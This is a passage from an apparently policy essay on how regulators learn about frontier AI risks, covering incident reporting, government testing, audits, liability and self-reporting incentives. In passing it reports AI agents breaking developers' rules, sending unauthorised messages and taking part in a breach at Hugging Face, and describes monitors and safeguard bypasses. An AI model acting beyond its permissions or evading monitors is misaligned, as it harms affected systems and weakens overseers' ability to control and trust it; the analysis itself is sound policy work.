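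OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work independently for extended periods. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. This mattered because OpenAI read its own framework as requiring certain safeguards for internal use only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy.

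OpenAI therefore lacked a good measure of a property that determined whether it owed extra safeguards, but there is no evidence that it avoided building a better one to escape those safeguards. Long-range autonomy is hard to test, and OpenAI said it was working on the problem. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to measure it well, because customers pay for agents that can work unattended for hours.

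Developers probably have less commercial reason to investigate dangers that fall mainly on strangers. Learning exactly how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon does not increase its developer's sales. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers some theoretical support. It analyzes a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full benefit. The paper covers safety investment in general, so applying its result to testing is an inference.

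The behaviour on record only partly fits that inference, because OpenAI did testing and monitoring that a company trying to stay ignorant would not have done. It ran four sets of biology tests on GPT-5.3-Codex and had outside testers spend 3,526 hours attacking a system that blocks dangerous cyber requests. It then published the embarrassing results: six methods that defeated the system on every test request, and 132 cases that it should have blocked but did not. OpenAI had begun monitoring models in internal use about five months earlier, around the time SB 53 became law, and by February it was monitoring all internal use of its coding agent through standard tools.

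OpenAI was not running its monitors for agents' reasoning on the tests that led to the July breach. Sceptics can reasonably cite this as a case of a company failing to look where the danger was. It could equally have been an oversight, and nothing published so far links it to a reporting duty. A better test would compare how much each developer spent looking for dangers before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the companies hold those figures.

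### Requiring the test as well as the report

If a duty to report discourages testing, legislators can require the testing too. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government with perfect control over what firms investigate should also make them disclose what they find. They add that governments have achieved only limited control over what firms investigate, because regulators do not know enough about the products.

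The examples come from American consumer law. Bicycle makers must test whether the brakes will stop a rider weighing 150 pounds, but they do not have to test them with a heavier rider or check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame of a set intensity and check its fire resistance over 30 minutes. They do not have to find out what happens after that, or whether the smoke is poisonous. These tests guarantee a minimum of knowledge, but a firm that wants to avoid learning more can stop there.

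An AI testing rule would have the same weakness and would go out of date faster. OpenAI introduced its simulated-network test in April 2025 and overhauled its hacking challenges that July, removing tasks that had become trivial. It then added scenarios to the network test in August, November and February 2026. A statute that named the April version would have been outdated within months, so an agency would need the power to update the required tests.

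Reporting rules also leave developers some choice about how thoroughly they test. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in the web-application benchmark because of technical problems with the set-up. It disclosed the omission, which may be harmless. But a law that merely required developers to run the benchmark would let them decide how many challenges to skip, how many attempts to give the model and which tools to provide, so a developer that wanted a low score could probably get one without falsifying anything.

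The EU's AI Act already requires evaluations. For internal use, the American state laws require only a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that has assessed little will have little to summarise. A California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required safety testing of some models before release, as Constantin notes. OpenAI's August proposal for compulsory monitoring during training and evaluation would also require developers to examine their models. Constantin adds that OpenAI has not said whether it will monitor models during training if the law stays as it is, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the amendment would change.

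Legislators could instead require strict safeguards by default and relax them only for a developer that had shown they were unnecessary. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable because it could not rule out that the model was. Under such a law, a developer would want evidence that it didn't need the safeguards, as Leitner and Yilmaz's bank wants a model when it cannot invest without one. But the developer might also look for the crudest evidence that officials would accept, as the bank with a debt of 1 does.

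### Events that do not fit the definition

A developer that has looked and found something still has to decide how to classify it. The deception category in the American state laws leaves the most room for interpretation, because its main terms are undefined. If the developer interprets any of them in its own favour, it need not file a report under that category, and officials may never learn that the question arose.

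Companies probably don't need to describe most incidents strategically to avoid reporting them. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI systems that break their developers' rules, notes that nearly every incident in its collection appears to fall outside California's definition, though it leaves the legal analysis of particular cases to others. The law's narrowness explains those omissions better than evasion by the companies does. Strategic description becomes a concern when an incident is close to meeting the definition, and more incidents will be if legislators widen it.

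A February 2026 dispute over SB 53's duty to follow published safety frameworks shows how much can depend on a company's own description of its framework and model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, a judgment based on its substitute tests and its own experts' opinions.

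The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's reading may be sincere, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it after a doubt arose, and then decided that the rule did not cover its model, based on a property it could not measure well. The case concerned safeguards, but a developer has the same freedom when classifying an incident.

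Definitions are also only the last of several points at which an event can be lost. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's scope. The losses compound, so if 80% of events survived each of the six stages, only about 26% would reach the database. Events reported under a law pass through similar stages, and a wider definition reduces losses only at the last one.

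Arnold and Llerena's proposal to combine broad triggers with short reports is also the usual reply to strategic description. A developer has less to gain from arguing about categories if almost any unauthorised action by an agent counts and a report takes ten minutes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests replacing narrative text with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. Broad categories protect privacy and make reports easier to count, but they lose detail. For example, "unauthorised use of an outside system" could cover both the visa applications and the break-in at Hugging Face.

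Officials would therefore need a way to ask for more. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes staged disclosure for algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a job. Companies would first supply information that is easy to provide and reveals no secrets, such as error rates for different groups. If this information showed a suspicious pattern, the company would have to explain it and might have to disclose more. The equivalent for frontier developers might be a monthly count of each type of event, with a detailed report on any type that rose sharply.

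*Deviant Machines* argues for counting contained cases, in which safeguards worked, as well as failures. The count would show officials roughly how often agents try to break the rules. It would also make suspiciously clean records easier to spot, since a developer that runs thousands of agents and reports no contained cases either has unusually obedient models or is missing attempts.

### More reports than anyone can read

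*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that widening the scope of mandatory reporting may increase the burden on the authorities that receive the reports, especially if people have to review them by hand.

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains how too much information can disable an agency. Its main example is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writing rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. The law requires the agency to consider everything that companies and others submit, but it doesn't limit how much they submit or charge them for the time officials spend reading it. Appeal courts, by contrast, restrict the page count, margins and font size of a lawyer's brief, so the lawyer has to decide what matters. Wagner calls the lack of such discipline "filter failure".

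Companies have good reason to send more, because they may be unable to raise a point in court later if they leave it out of their comments. Their lawyers therefore put in everything. The material grows longer and more technical, and groups with little money drop out because they cannot afford to read it. In one study Wagner cites, industry commented on 96% of the EPA's hazardous-waste rules and environmental groups on 44%. The agency then has nobody to help it separate the important arguments from the trivial ones. Wagner calls the result "information capture", meaning that a party gains control of a decision through the volume and cost of its information. This can happen even if officials are honest and determined and the company never set out to overwhelm them.

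The theory applies only partly to incident reports. A developer filing one is not trying to shape a particular rule, and it does not lose a right of appeal by leaving something out. It may still report too much so that it can later say it told the government. Confidentiality also removes one of the filters Wagner considers most useful, because rivals and campaign groups cannot read the reports and tell officials which ones to worry about.

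Many of the reports governments receive could be false alarms. OpenAI uses a monitor to detect dangerous cyber activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex. In a test on deliberately difficult examples, only about 24% of the model responses it flagged belonged in the categories it was looking for. OpenAI accepts false alarms to catch more real cases, but it acknowledges that they create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem for its own reviewers. Government reviewers would face the same problem if a law required developers to report every alert.

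Suppose developers sent 10,000 such alerts a year to an office with five analysts, each of whom could check two a day. Over 220 working days, they would check 2,200 alerts. If they chose alerts at random, they would find about 530 of the 2,410 real events.

Agencies can do better than choose at random. Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, accepts most of Wagner's diagnosis but argues that agencies can defend themselves. Trial judges control large cases with orders that limit what the parties may demand and focus them on the main issues. Agencies could train their staff to use similar methods. For incident reports, this would mean requiring a standard form that ranks severity, reviewing the worst cases immediately, and sampling the rest to check that developers are ranking honestly. Wagner wrote when people had to read every page, but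 an agency could now use AI models for much of the sorting. It would have to consider whether to trust a developer's model to sort reports about that developer.

Triage by severity can itself miss problems, because events that look insignificant one at a time can add up to something serious. Officials would have to read the minor reports together to notice, and few laws provide for that. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that leaves out American and Chinese rules, finds no reporting duty that requires anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare them across models. The unauthorised message that one OpenAI agent sent another on 12 May would probably have ranked near the bottom in any triage by severity.

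## The case for governments looking for themselves

Officials can avoid some of these problems by inspecting models and records and questioning staff themselves. Regulators of other dangerous industries do this routinely. Kwon and Casper note that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work at nuclear facilities and have real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. An AI regulator would first have to identify the companies to inspect.

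### Finding the firms a law covers

An agency normally establishes that a law applies to a company, then demands information, checks compliance and punishes violations. Kwon and Casper describe how this sequence fails for models that a company uses only internally. Whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and how the company is using it. The company has those facts, but the agency cannot demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

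The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would entitle the Department of Energy to a developer's code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would have to know whom to ask. It would also ban developers that do not comply from deploying their models, but it counts a model as deployed only once it leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful model internally for years in breach of the bill, and officials would probably find out only if an employee told them or the company released the model.

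Governments know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models, though officials may not know which internal models these companies have. The problem is more serious with a company that nobody is watching, such as an investment fund that trains a large model for its own trading and never sells access to it.

Registration makes companies responsible for identifying themselves to the government. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. Officials will then have a list of companies to question, and failing to register will itself be illegal. Someone will still have to find developers that hide, and the investment fund would be exempt if its revenue were below $500 million. Kwon and Casper also point out that the New York register will identify developers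 but not their internal systems. California has no equivalent register.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues for registering AI models with the government, an idea Hadfield first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. A developer would tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential. Businesses that bought access to a model would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

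Enforcement through buyers is clever because it gets thousands of companies to do the checking and works on foreign developers too. But it misses models that never leave the company, since they have no buyers, and Hadfield's duty applies to developers seeking to deploy a model in the country. To cover internal models, legislators would have to attach the duty to the training run, as President Biden's 2023 order did. A developer could still conceal a run, but the run would need many chips, and the companies that sold or rented them would know something about it.

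### What government testers see

Once officials know about a model, they can test it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this testing. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so five developers now give it access voluntarily.

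CAISI tests models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing is especially useful for questions about weapons, because the correct answers may be secret, and a developer without access to them could not grade its model's responses.

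Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before deployment. It has tested more than 30 of them. Both British and foreign developers take part voluntarily. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this voluntary arrangement but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

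Government testers can give every developer's model the same test, which no developer can easily do with its rivals' unreleased models. They can also check a company's claims about its safeguards, as the British institute did when it found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. They learn much less about incidents during training, or about whether anyone inside the company reads the monitoring alerts. They also see only the models a developer brings them. OpenAI never meant to release the research model mainly responsible for the July breach, so tests tied to release would not have covered it.

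### From voluntary testing to export controls

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

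The benchmarks concern hacking, so the framework might never cover a model that is exceptionally good at biology but mediocre at hacking. It also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), although governments can download and test those themselves.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when it directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

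Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any bypass. It added that the US government, the British institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, as part of thousands of hours of testing. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

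The government did not publish the directive, so outsiders cannot check that account against it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the most likely legal basis is the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

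Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report from Amazon and criticises the government for acting without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. If that account is right, the episode is weak support for direct testing, because the government had spent weeks examining the model but acted on another company's report.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Its letter relied on several commitments by Anthropic, including to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on how to release future ones (Cyber Security News, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke them. This amounted to a reporting duty for a single company, with a heavier penalty than SB 53's $1 million fine, since losing two flagship models for over two weeks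 almost certainly cost Anthropic more than that.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps work like a licensing system, because a developer that declines a voluntary request now knows what Commerce can do. The Center is an advocacy group critical of the administration, but it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a power with no statute, published criteria or appeal behind it.

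The threat gives developers more reason to allow testers access than they had in May. But it also gives them more reason to worry about what officials will do with the results, particularly because the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

### Staff, computing power and deadlines

A government that examines AI models itself needs staff who can understand what they find. The British institute has examined about 30 models in roughly two years, or one every three or four weeks. More than 200 models may exceed the American computing threshold by 2030, and many will change after release. The institute would have to grow a great deal or choose which models to skip.

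American funding is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations and leaves open what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as developing the benchmarks.

Testing also takes computing power, and having too little biases the result. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the British institute warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's cyber capabilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Suppose a model breaks into a test server in 2% of its attempts. Testers who run ten attempts have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, compared with 98% if they run 200. An agency with a small budget could honestly report that a dangerous model had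 failed to break in, and the developer could then quote that report.

The time available is also short. A May draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days. For comparison, David Rein of METR needed three weeks to attack part of one company's internal monitoring and security systems.

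The order does not delay a release if the 30 days run out before the testers finish. A developer can therefore release a model on schedule even if it supplied the model late or without the tools needed to test it properly. The British institute had a similar problem with the final version of GPT-5.5, which it could not test properly. Legislators could start the 30 days only once testers had everything they needed, which would at least remove the incentive to deliver late. They could also forbid release until the agency had reported, but that would be a licensing system, and an understaffed agency could then delay a harmless product for months.

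### When the firm pays its own auditor

Governments that lack the staff to inspect developers themselves can rely on private auditors, as Illinois will from 2028. The developer pays for the audit, and the auditor can learn about safety practices that testing the finished model would not reveal. But the auditor may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state's regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half the plants, chosen at random,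 moved to the new system, while the rest stayed under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

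Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Emissions from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the usual variation between plants.

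Repeat checks work even if they cover only a fraction of the readings. If officials recheck one reading in five at random, an auditor who falsifies five readings has about a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵). But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot fully separate the effect of these checks from that of random assignment or central payment.

Illinois has adopted only part of this. Its rules on independence still let developers choose and pay their auditors, the two features of the old Gujarat system that the experiment removed. An agency could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its new AI office, so such a fee would not be very new.

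The Gujarat result will not transfer perfectly to AI. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure the particles in a chimney, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. An AI audit would need to include some checks that a second person could repeat, such as rerunning a sample of tests or counting the alerts staff had opened. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors who do not already work for one of the companies, and the field is small.

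### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors with legal powers do not need the firm to choose or pay them. The European Commission's demands for information and California's subpoenas can reveal more than testing, because officials can use them to obtain logs, messages and abandoned plans. But Kwon and Casper's circular problem still applies, because officials may see no sign of an internal model that would prompt them to ask about it.

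For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants in Gujarat and assigned the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more than before. The random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than visits the regulator chose using what it already knew. The researchers estimated that the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

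A regulator could easily visit every frontier developer, but it would have difficulty choosing which of each one's many training runs, test environments and server logs to examine. Even brief incident reports would help it choose, so supporters of inspection have a strong reason to want reporting duties as well.

Employees can also tell an inspector where to look and reveal that an unregistered company has a frontier model. Under SB 53, when an employee uses a large developer's anonymous internal channel, the developer must send them monthly updates on its investigation. But the law protects only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains servers and notices strange traffic from an agent might not qualify.

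Kwon and Casper point out that even a protected employee has to recognise that something is wrong, realise that the law covers it, and accept the risk to their career. When an OpenAI team saw agents breaking the rules in May 2026, a channel for telling the government would have helped only if someone on the team had thought the matter worth reporting. Employees can supply leads, but an agency could not rely on them for a steady view of what a company is doing.

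### What happens to the information

A government can learn a great deal about AI without the public learning anything. The Trump administration finalised its testing framework in early August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the documents. It wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it has, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

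The government and the group agreed on a narrower request in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's index of what it withheld lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes and privileged internal documents.

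There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking benchmark would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. It is much harder to see why the terms on which companies take part should be secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article by the same author as the Center for American Progress piece, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has been allowed to read it. A smaller developer could be subject to rules that its larger rivals have seen but it has not.

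The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's older agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Britain has been more open. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published an overview of two years of results, covering hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). The overview lets outsiders see roughly what the government is seeing, though it gives customers little help in judging a particular model.

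Officials may also struggle to share information with each other. California can send incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to foreign governments. New York can send them to other governmental entities, including the state attorney general. Once a federal agency receives a report, the state's exemption from public records requests may no longer protect it, and the developer would have to rely on federal exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

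Sharing results in the other direction, from the federal government to the states, looks harder. The executive order makes the government's access to models subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and contains no procedure for passing results to the states. If CAISI or the National Security Agency found in a classified test that a model could break into hospital networks, California's Office of Emergency Services might not hear about it, even while reading the developer's much milder summary of the same model. Federal evaluators do share results with one another through an interagency taskforce that CAISI convenes.

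Pooling everything in one place creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could become a target for attackers. The risk is greatest if an agency keeps copies of model weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's controls. Testing a model on the developer's servers avoids this, but it lets the developer watch the test.

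Allied governments face the same uncertainty. American and British officials both tested Fable before its launch, and each could have found something the other missed. But Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to the models it most needs to test, and Britain has no law to restore that access.

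## The case for changing what candour costs the firm

Reports, audits and inspections are all meant to give officials knowledge that developers hold. Two other proposals would change the developer's incentives. Supporters of liability want a company to pay for the harm it causes, so that it uses what it knows to prevent harm even if officials never find out. Others want to protect a company legally when it is candid, so that it tells officials more.

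### Paying for harm

The regulator in the earlier example wanted a safeguard worth 7 to the public and could not tell whether it cost the firm 2 or 6. Suppose the 7 is the expected harm the safeguard prevents, and courts make the firm pay for all the harm it causes. The firm will then install the safeguard at either cost. Officials do not need to know the cost, so the firm earns no information rent. They also do not need to know what the firm would have done anyway, because the public pays it nothing.

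Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with direct regulation on four points:

- Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because the companies then decide how much care to take.
- It works badly when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for.
- It also works badly when a company might escape a lawsuit, for instance because victims cannot tell who hurt them.
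- Both approaches have administrative costs. Liability uses courts and lawyers mainly after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones.

Shavell concluded that societies broadly choose well between liability and regulation. They leave typical accidents mainly to liability, and regulate activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI developers know more than officials, which favours liability, but the worst harms could exceed any company's assets and some would be hard to trace, which favours regulation.

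The form of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require.

Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent under strict liability. Customers who know they will be fully compensated for any injury have no reason to care how dangerous a product is. A bad test result therefore does not reduce demand, and the firm has no reason to hide it. The result still affects what customers buy, because a firm that expects to pay more in damages charges a higher price. Under negligence, firms avoid liability by taking the required care. Customers bear the remaining harm, so firms want to hide bad results.

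Strict liability does less to encourage testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's example where harm is probably high, a strictly liable firm that has not tested expects to pay damages of 5.5 per sale. It can profit only from the 10% of customers who value the product at 7, and makes 0.15 per potential customer. A firm that has tested makes 1 if the harm is 4 and 0.1 if it is 6, or 0.325 on average. The test is therefore worth 0.175, the same as under a duty to disclose. The cheapest test costs 0.2, so firms still don't test.

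That calculation is probably too pessimistic for AI. Unlike the firms in the model, a developer that found a dangerous flaw could often fix it and avoid the damages, which would make the test worth more.

Sometimes customers can take precautions too, and then the equivalence no longer holds. Polinsky and Shavell note that a strictly liable firm would want to publish even bad news so that customers would use the product carefully. A developer that had to pay for damage its agents caused would have a good reason to tell customers which permissions were unsafe to grant.

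### When the firm cannot pay or nobody can trace the harm

These results assume that the firm pays in full. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, studied what happens when it does not. Society would like the firm to choose the level of care x that minimises:

x + p(x) × h

Here x is also the cost of that care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and h is the harm. The firm instead minimises:

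x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The chance that someone sues after an accident is q, and y is the value of everything the firm owns. The firm ignores any harm above y and discounts the rest by its chance of escaping a lawsuit.

Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution is then worth $1 billion to society. If the developer has assets of $20 billion and a 50% chance of being sued, the precaution saves it only $100 million in expected damages, so it would refuse to spend more than a tenth of what the precaution is worth to society.

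Regulation does better than liability in this model if firms have few enough assets, are unlikely enough to be sued, or pose such similar risks that one standard suits them all. In many other cases the best policy combines the two. A regulator can then set a lower minimum standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of damages leads the riskier firms to exceed it. If that threat is weak enough, though, liability adds nothing because no firm does more than the standard requires.

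For AI, this suggests relying on liability for moderate, traceable harm and on regulation for catastrophes. Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the risk that firms do not, and can set a standard to correct their underestimates. Classified tests could give the government that kind of knowledge about weapons risks.

Even moderate harm may be hard to trace to a developer. If OpenAI had never discovered that its agents were involved in the July breach, or had discovered it and said nothing, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue.

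When companies escape liability for some accidents, courts can try to compensate by raising damages for the others. If a company pays for only one accident in five, charging it five times the harm restores its incentive to take care. But this works only if the company can afford the larger sum, and it increases what the company gains by avoiding detection.

American courts also generally limit strict liability to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts the danger condition but rejects the rarity condition, because it exempts common activities, such as hunting and construction, however dangerous they are. Training a frontier model would probably count as uncommon, since only a handful of companies do it, but running an AI agent may soon be too common to qualify.

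Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes a detailed case for liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. No court could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose that for every 100 contained accidents of some type, there is one catastrophe that causes $100 billion of harm, for which nobody could collect damages. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each contained accident would make developers pay for the catastrophic risk in advance.

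Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Rune Kvist and colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers would set standards, check that companies met them and charge more for greater risk. The company sells cover for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though insurers have played this role for fire and car safety. If an insurer cannot see how careful a developer is, insurance may make the developer less careful, because the developer no longer bears the full cost of its accidents. Insurers also need a record of past losses. Hoefer argues that shared incident reports would show them which controls reduce risk, so the case for insurance depends partly on developers being willing to report.

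### A lower penalty for firms that report

Economists have also studied how to make a firm report its own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts with an authority that inspects firms at random and fines those it catches. If the chance of detection is 20% and the fine is 50, a firm that breaks the rule expects to pay 10, so it breaks the rule only if it gains at least that much.

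Now let a firm that reports its own violation pay 10 and avoid inspection. Breaking the rule still costs 10 on average, so the same firms break it as before, but they now have no reason to hide. (A penalty slightly below 10 would give them a definite reason to report.) In general, the penalty for a firm that reports is:

r = p × s

Here r is the penalty for a firm that reports its own violation, p is the chance of detection, and s is the fine for a firm that officials catch. The authority saves money because it needs to inspect only the firms that have not reported a violation. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms break the rule. Without self-reporting, the authority must inspect 200 firms to maintain a 20% chance of detection. If all 300 violators report themselves, it can maintain that chance by inspecting 140 of the remaining 700.

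A firm that reports its own violation must still face some penalty. If the authority waived it completely, a firm could break the rule whenever it stood to gain, then report itself to avoid punishment.

If the firm is risk-averse, willing to pay extra to avoid uncertainty, it might pay up to 12 to avoid a 20% chance of being fined 50. The authority can then charge 12 for reporting without changing how many firms break the rule. The firm is as well off as if it had stayed silent, and the authority collects 2 more on average than it would have in fines.

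If the chance of detection is only 1%, the penalty for reporting has to fall to 0.5, which will deter almost nobody. A discount designed for the average firm can also fail with a firm that knows its violation is unusually well hidden. If that firm's chance of detection is 5%, it expects to lose 2.5 by staying silent and will not volunteer to pay 10. A developer whose model misbehaves on its own servers could easily be in this position. Kaplow and Shavell add that firms may stay silent because they underestimate the penalty or do not realise that they have done anything reportable.

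Their model also leaves out the other losses that a report can bring, such as lawsuits, departing customers and stricter rules. These can be added in one step. If they come to L whenever the event becomes known, the firm reports only when:

r + L ≤ p × (s + L)

With a 20% chance of detection and a fine of 50, the firm stays silent once L exceeds 12.5, even if officials waive the whole fine for a firm that reports. At SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million and the same chance of detection, any further loss above $250,000 would make silence cheaper. A single serious lawsuit could easily cost a developer more than that. Officials who control only the fine therefore have little to offer in exchange for a report.

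Kaplow and Shavell's work still has practical lessons for AI regulators. When their model covers several kinds of violation, officials most often inspect firms that report none and least often inspect firms that admit the worst. An AI agency might likewise direct most of its inspections at developers that report no violations.

The discount should depend on when the firm reports. When the authority knows something has happened but not who did it, as with the break-in at Hugging Face, a confession ends the search. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to someone who confesses while there is little evidence, and a small one to someone who waits until investigators are close.

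### Why an industry keeps quiet together

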